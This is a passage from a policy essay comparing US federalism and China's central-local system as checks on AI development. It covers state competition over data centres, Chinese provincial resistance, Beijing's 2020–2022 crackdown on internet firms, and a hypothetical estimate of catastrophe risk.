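This is a problem for the American argument too, because US states compete in the same way, which Vogel calls the Delaware effect. Whether strict or lenient rules spread depends largely on what a company can move. Companies can build a data centre in another state, so most states have offered tax breaks. A company such as OpenAI cannot move California's forty million residents, so California can set conditions on selling to them. Federalism is therefore more likely to restrain how companies sell AI than where they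 build computing power, at least until so many states refuse data centres that companies run out of good alternatives.

### What Chinese localities can resist

Chinese local governments sometimes obstruct what the central government wants. In 1985 Jiangxi, a poor southern province, was trying to keep pork cheap in its cities while richer neighbours were buying up its pigs. According to Montinola and colleagues, it set up tax offices on its border and charged for pigs that left. The offices hindered a national market. A city might similarly delay permits for another city's robotaxi company to help its own, but that would do little to make AI safer.

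Xu writes that Chinese subnational governments "divert and resist" national policies as well as carrying them out. Wu points out that they have often overinvested despite central instructions. In Wu's view, the central government always had the authority to control them but lacked the capacity. This is an important qualification to the fifth premise, because provinces can get away with a lot when Beijing isn't watching closely but have no right to continue once it is.

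Chinese local governments have mostly used their discretion to speed up AI. For example, they kept investing in it after Xi questioned whether every province should. Wu describes a similar pattern in data centres. National rules limited foreign ownership to 50%, and local governments that were short of capital brought in foreign investors through joint ventures. This practice helped to loosen the national limit, which the industry ministry started to relax in Beijing, Shanghai, Hainan and Shenzhen in April 2024.

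American federalism limits federal interference with states, while China's Party leadership can review, suspend, change or spread any local experiment. Wu recognises this difference but argues that the two countries are converging on fragmented regulation, in which local governments and companies play large parts. This may be right about who writes many of the rules, but it is less helpful for understanding who can overrule them.

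Another direct comparison, American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*, starts from the opposite concern. It favours an American win in the AI race and argues that local permits and overlapping authorities hold back American data centres. In China, it says, a national priority sets off competition between provinces, a dynamic that "has no American equivalent". Hangzhou, for example, offers computing vouchers that cover up to 60% of costs, in a programme worth 10 billion yuan over four years.

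That goes a little too far, since American states have competed for data centres with tax exemptions for years. But no president can make a governor join that competition or punish one who leaves it. When Governor Abbott paused grid connections in Texas, where AI companies badly wanted to build, the White House could not replace him, whereas Beijing could replace a provincial leader who did the same. This difference is the best evidence for the fifth premise, and it has as much to do with who controls officials' careers as with what the law says.

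### Beijing's faster brake

The strongest opposing argument is that China can stop a dangerous technology faster than any government in the United States can. Its treatment of internet companies between 2020 and 2022 shows how.

- **November 2020.** Regulators stopped Ant Group, a payments company affiliated with Alibaba, from selling shares to the public two days before trading was due to start. Ant had expected to raise more than $34 billion, which would have been a world record.
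- **April 2021.** The national market regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion) for abusing its market power.
- **July 2021.** The Cyberspace Administration of China ordered app stores to remove Didi, the country's main ride-hailing app, four days after the company listed its shares in New York. Later that month the central authorities banned profit-making companies from tutoring children in core school subjects, which destroyed most of a large industry.

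Hangzhou, Alibaba's home city, could not protect the company once Beijing had decided to act. The city had good reason to try, since Alibaba was its most famous employer, and the city's courts were friendly to online platforms. Wu cites a study of e-commerce cases between 2019 and 2021, about 94% of which went to a special internet court in Hangzhou. Judges upheld the platforms' own rules and decisions more than 98% of the time. In August 2021 the Party put Hangzhou's Party secretary under investigation for corruption.

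The campaign eased when the central government changed its mind. In April 2022, with the economy struggling, the Politburo promised to support the platform companies' healthy development. Didi returned to app stores in January 2023. Economic damage probably influenced the decision, but no court, province or legislature could have forced it.

The federal government can also act fast, as it did when it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its Fable 5 model. But that order was aimed at one company, which could have challenged it in court. In 2021 Beijing reshaped whole industries in a few months without having to defend its orders in court. If China's leaders became convinced that a certain kind of AI was about to cause a catastrophe, they could probably make Chinese companies stop training it within days.

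A central government's speed helps only if its leaders want to stop. Suppose they want a model released, and the only senior official who thinks it dangerous runs a province or state. A Chinese governor could warn Beijing in private and hope that someone listened. A governor of California could object in public, ask the legislature for a law and defend that law against the president in court. This might take too long, since lawmakers spent most of 2025 on SB 53, but the president could not remove the governor for trying.

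China's system is therefore safer when its leaders recognise a danger, while the American system is safer when federal leaders ignore a danger that a large state takes seriously. Both central governments currently want AI to advance quickly, which makes the American check more valuable than it would be if either were trying to slow AI down.

### If other countries carry on

A check in one country may achieve little if developers elsewhere continue. How much this matters depends on where the danger comes from and how foreign developers respond.

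In a hypothetical example, American and Chinese developers each have a 2% chance of causing a global catastrophe in a given year, so the combined risk is just under 4%. A state law that halved the American risk and changed nothing else would cut the total to about 3%, which would be well worth having even though most of the danger would remain. But if the law also slowed American companies, and Chinese developers took more risks for a chance to overtake them, the Chinese risk could rise to 3%. The total would then be back at almost 4%, cancelling the law's benefit.

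Nobody knows which of these is closer to the truth. A requirement to secure model weights or monitor internal tests should reduce the risk of an accident without delaying development much, so it is less likely to provoke a race than a long ban on training. This is a reason for states to prefer rules that make development safer over rules that only delay it.

States also cannot make treaties under the US Constitution, so California could not offer Beijing a binding deal in which both sides slow down AI development. Only the federal government could, and two-thirds of the Senate would have to approve a treaty. California has signed non-binding climate agreements with Guangdong and other Chinese provinces, and it could try something similar on AI safety, perhaps by sharing methods for testing models. Guangdong would need Beijing's approval before promising anything important.
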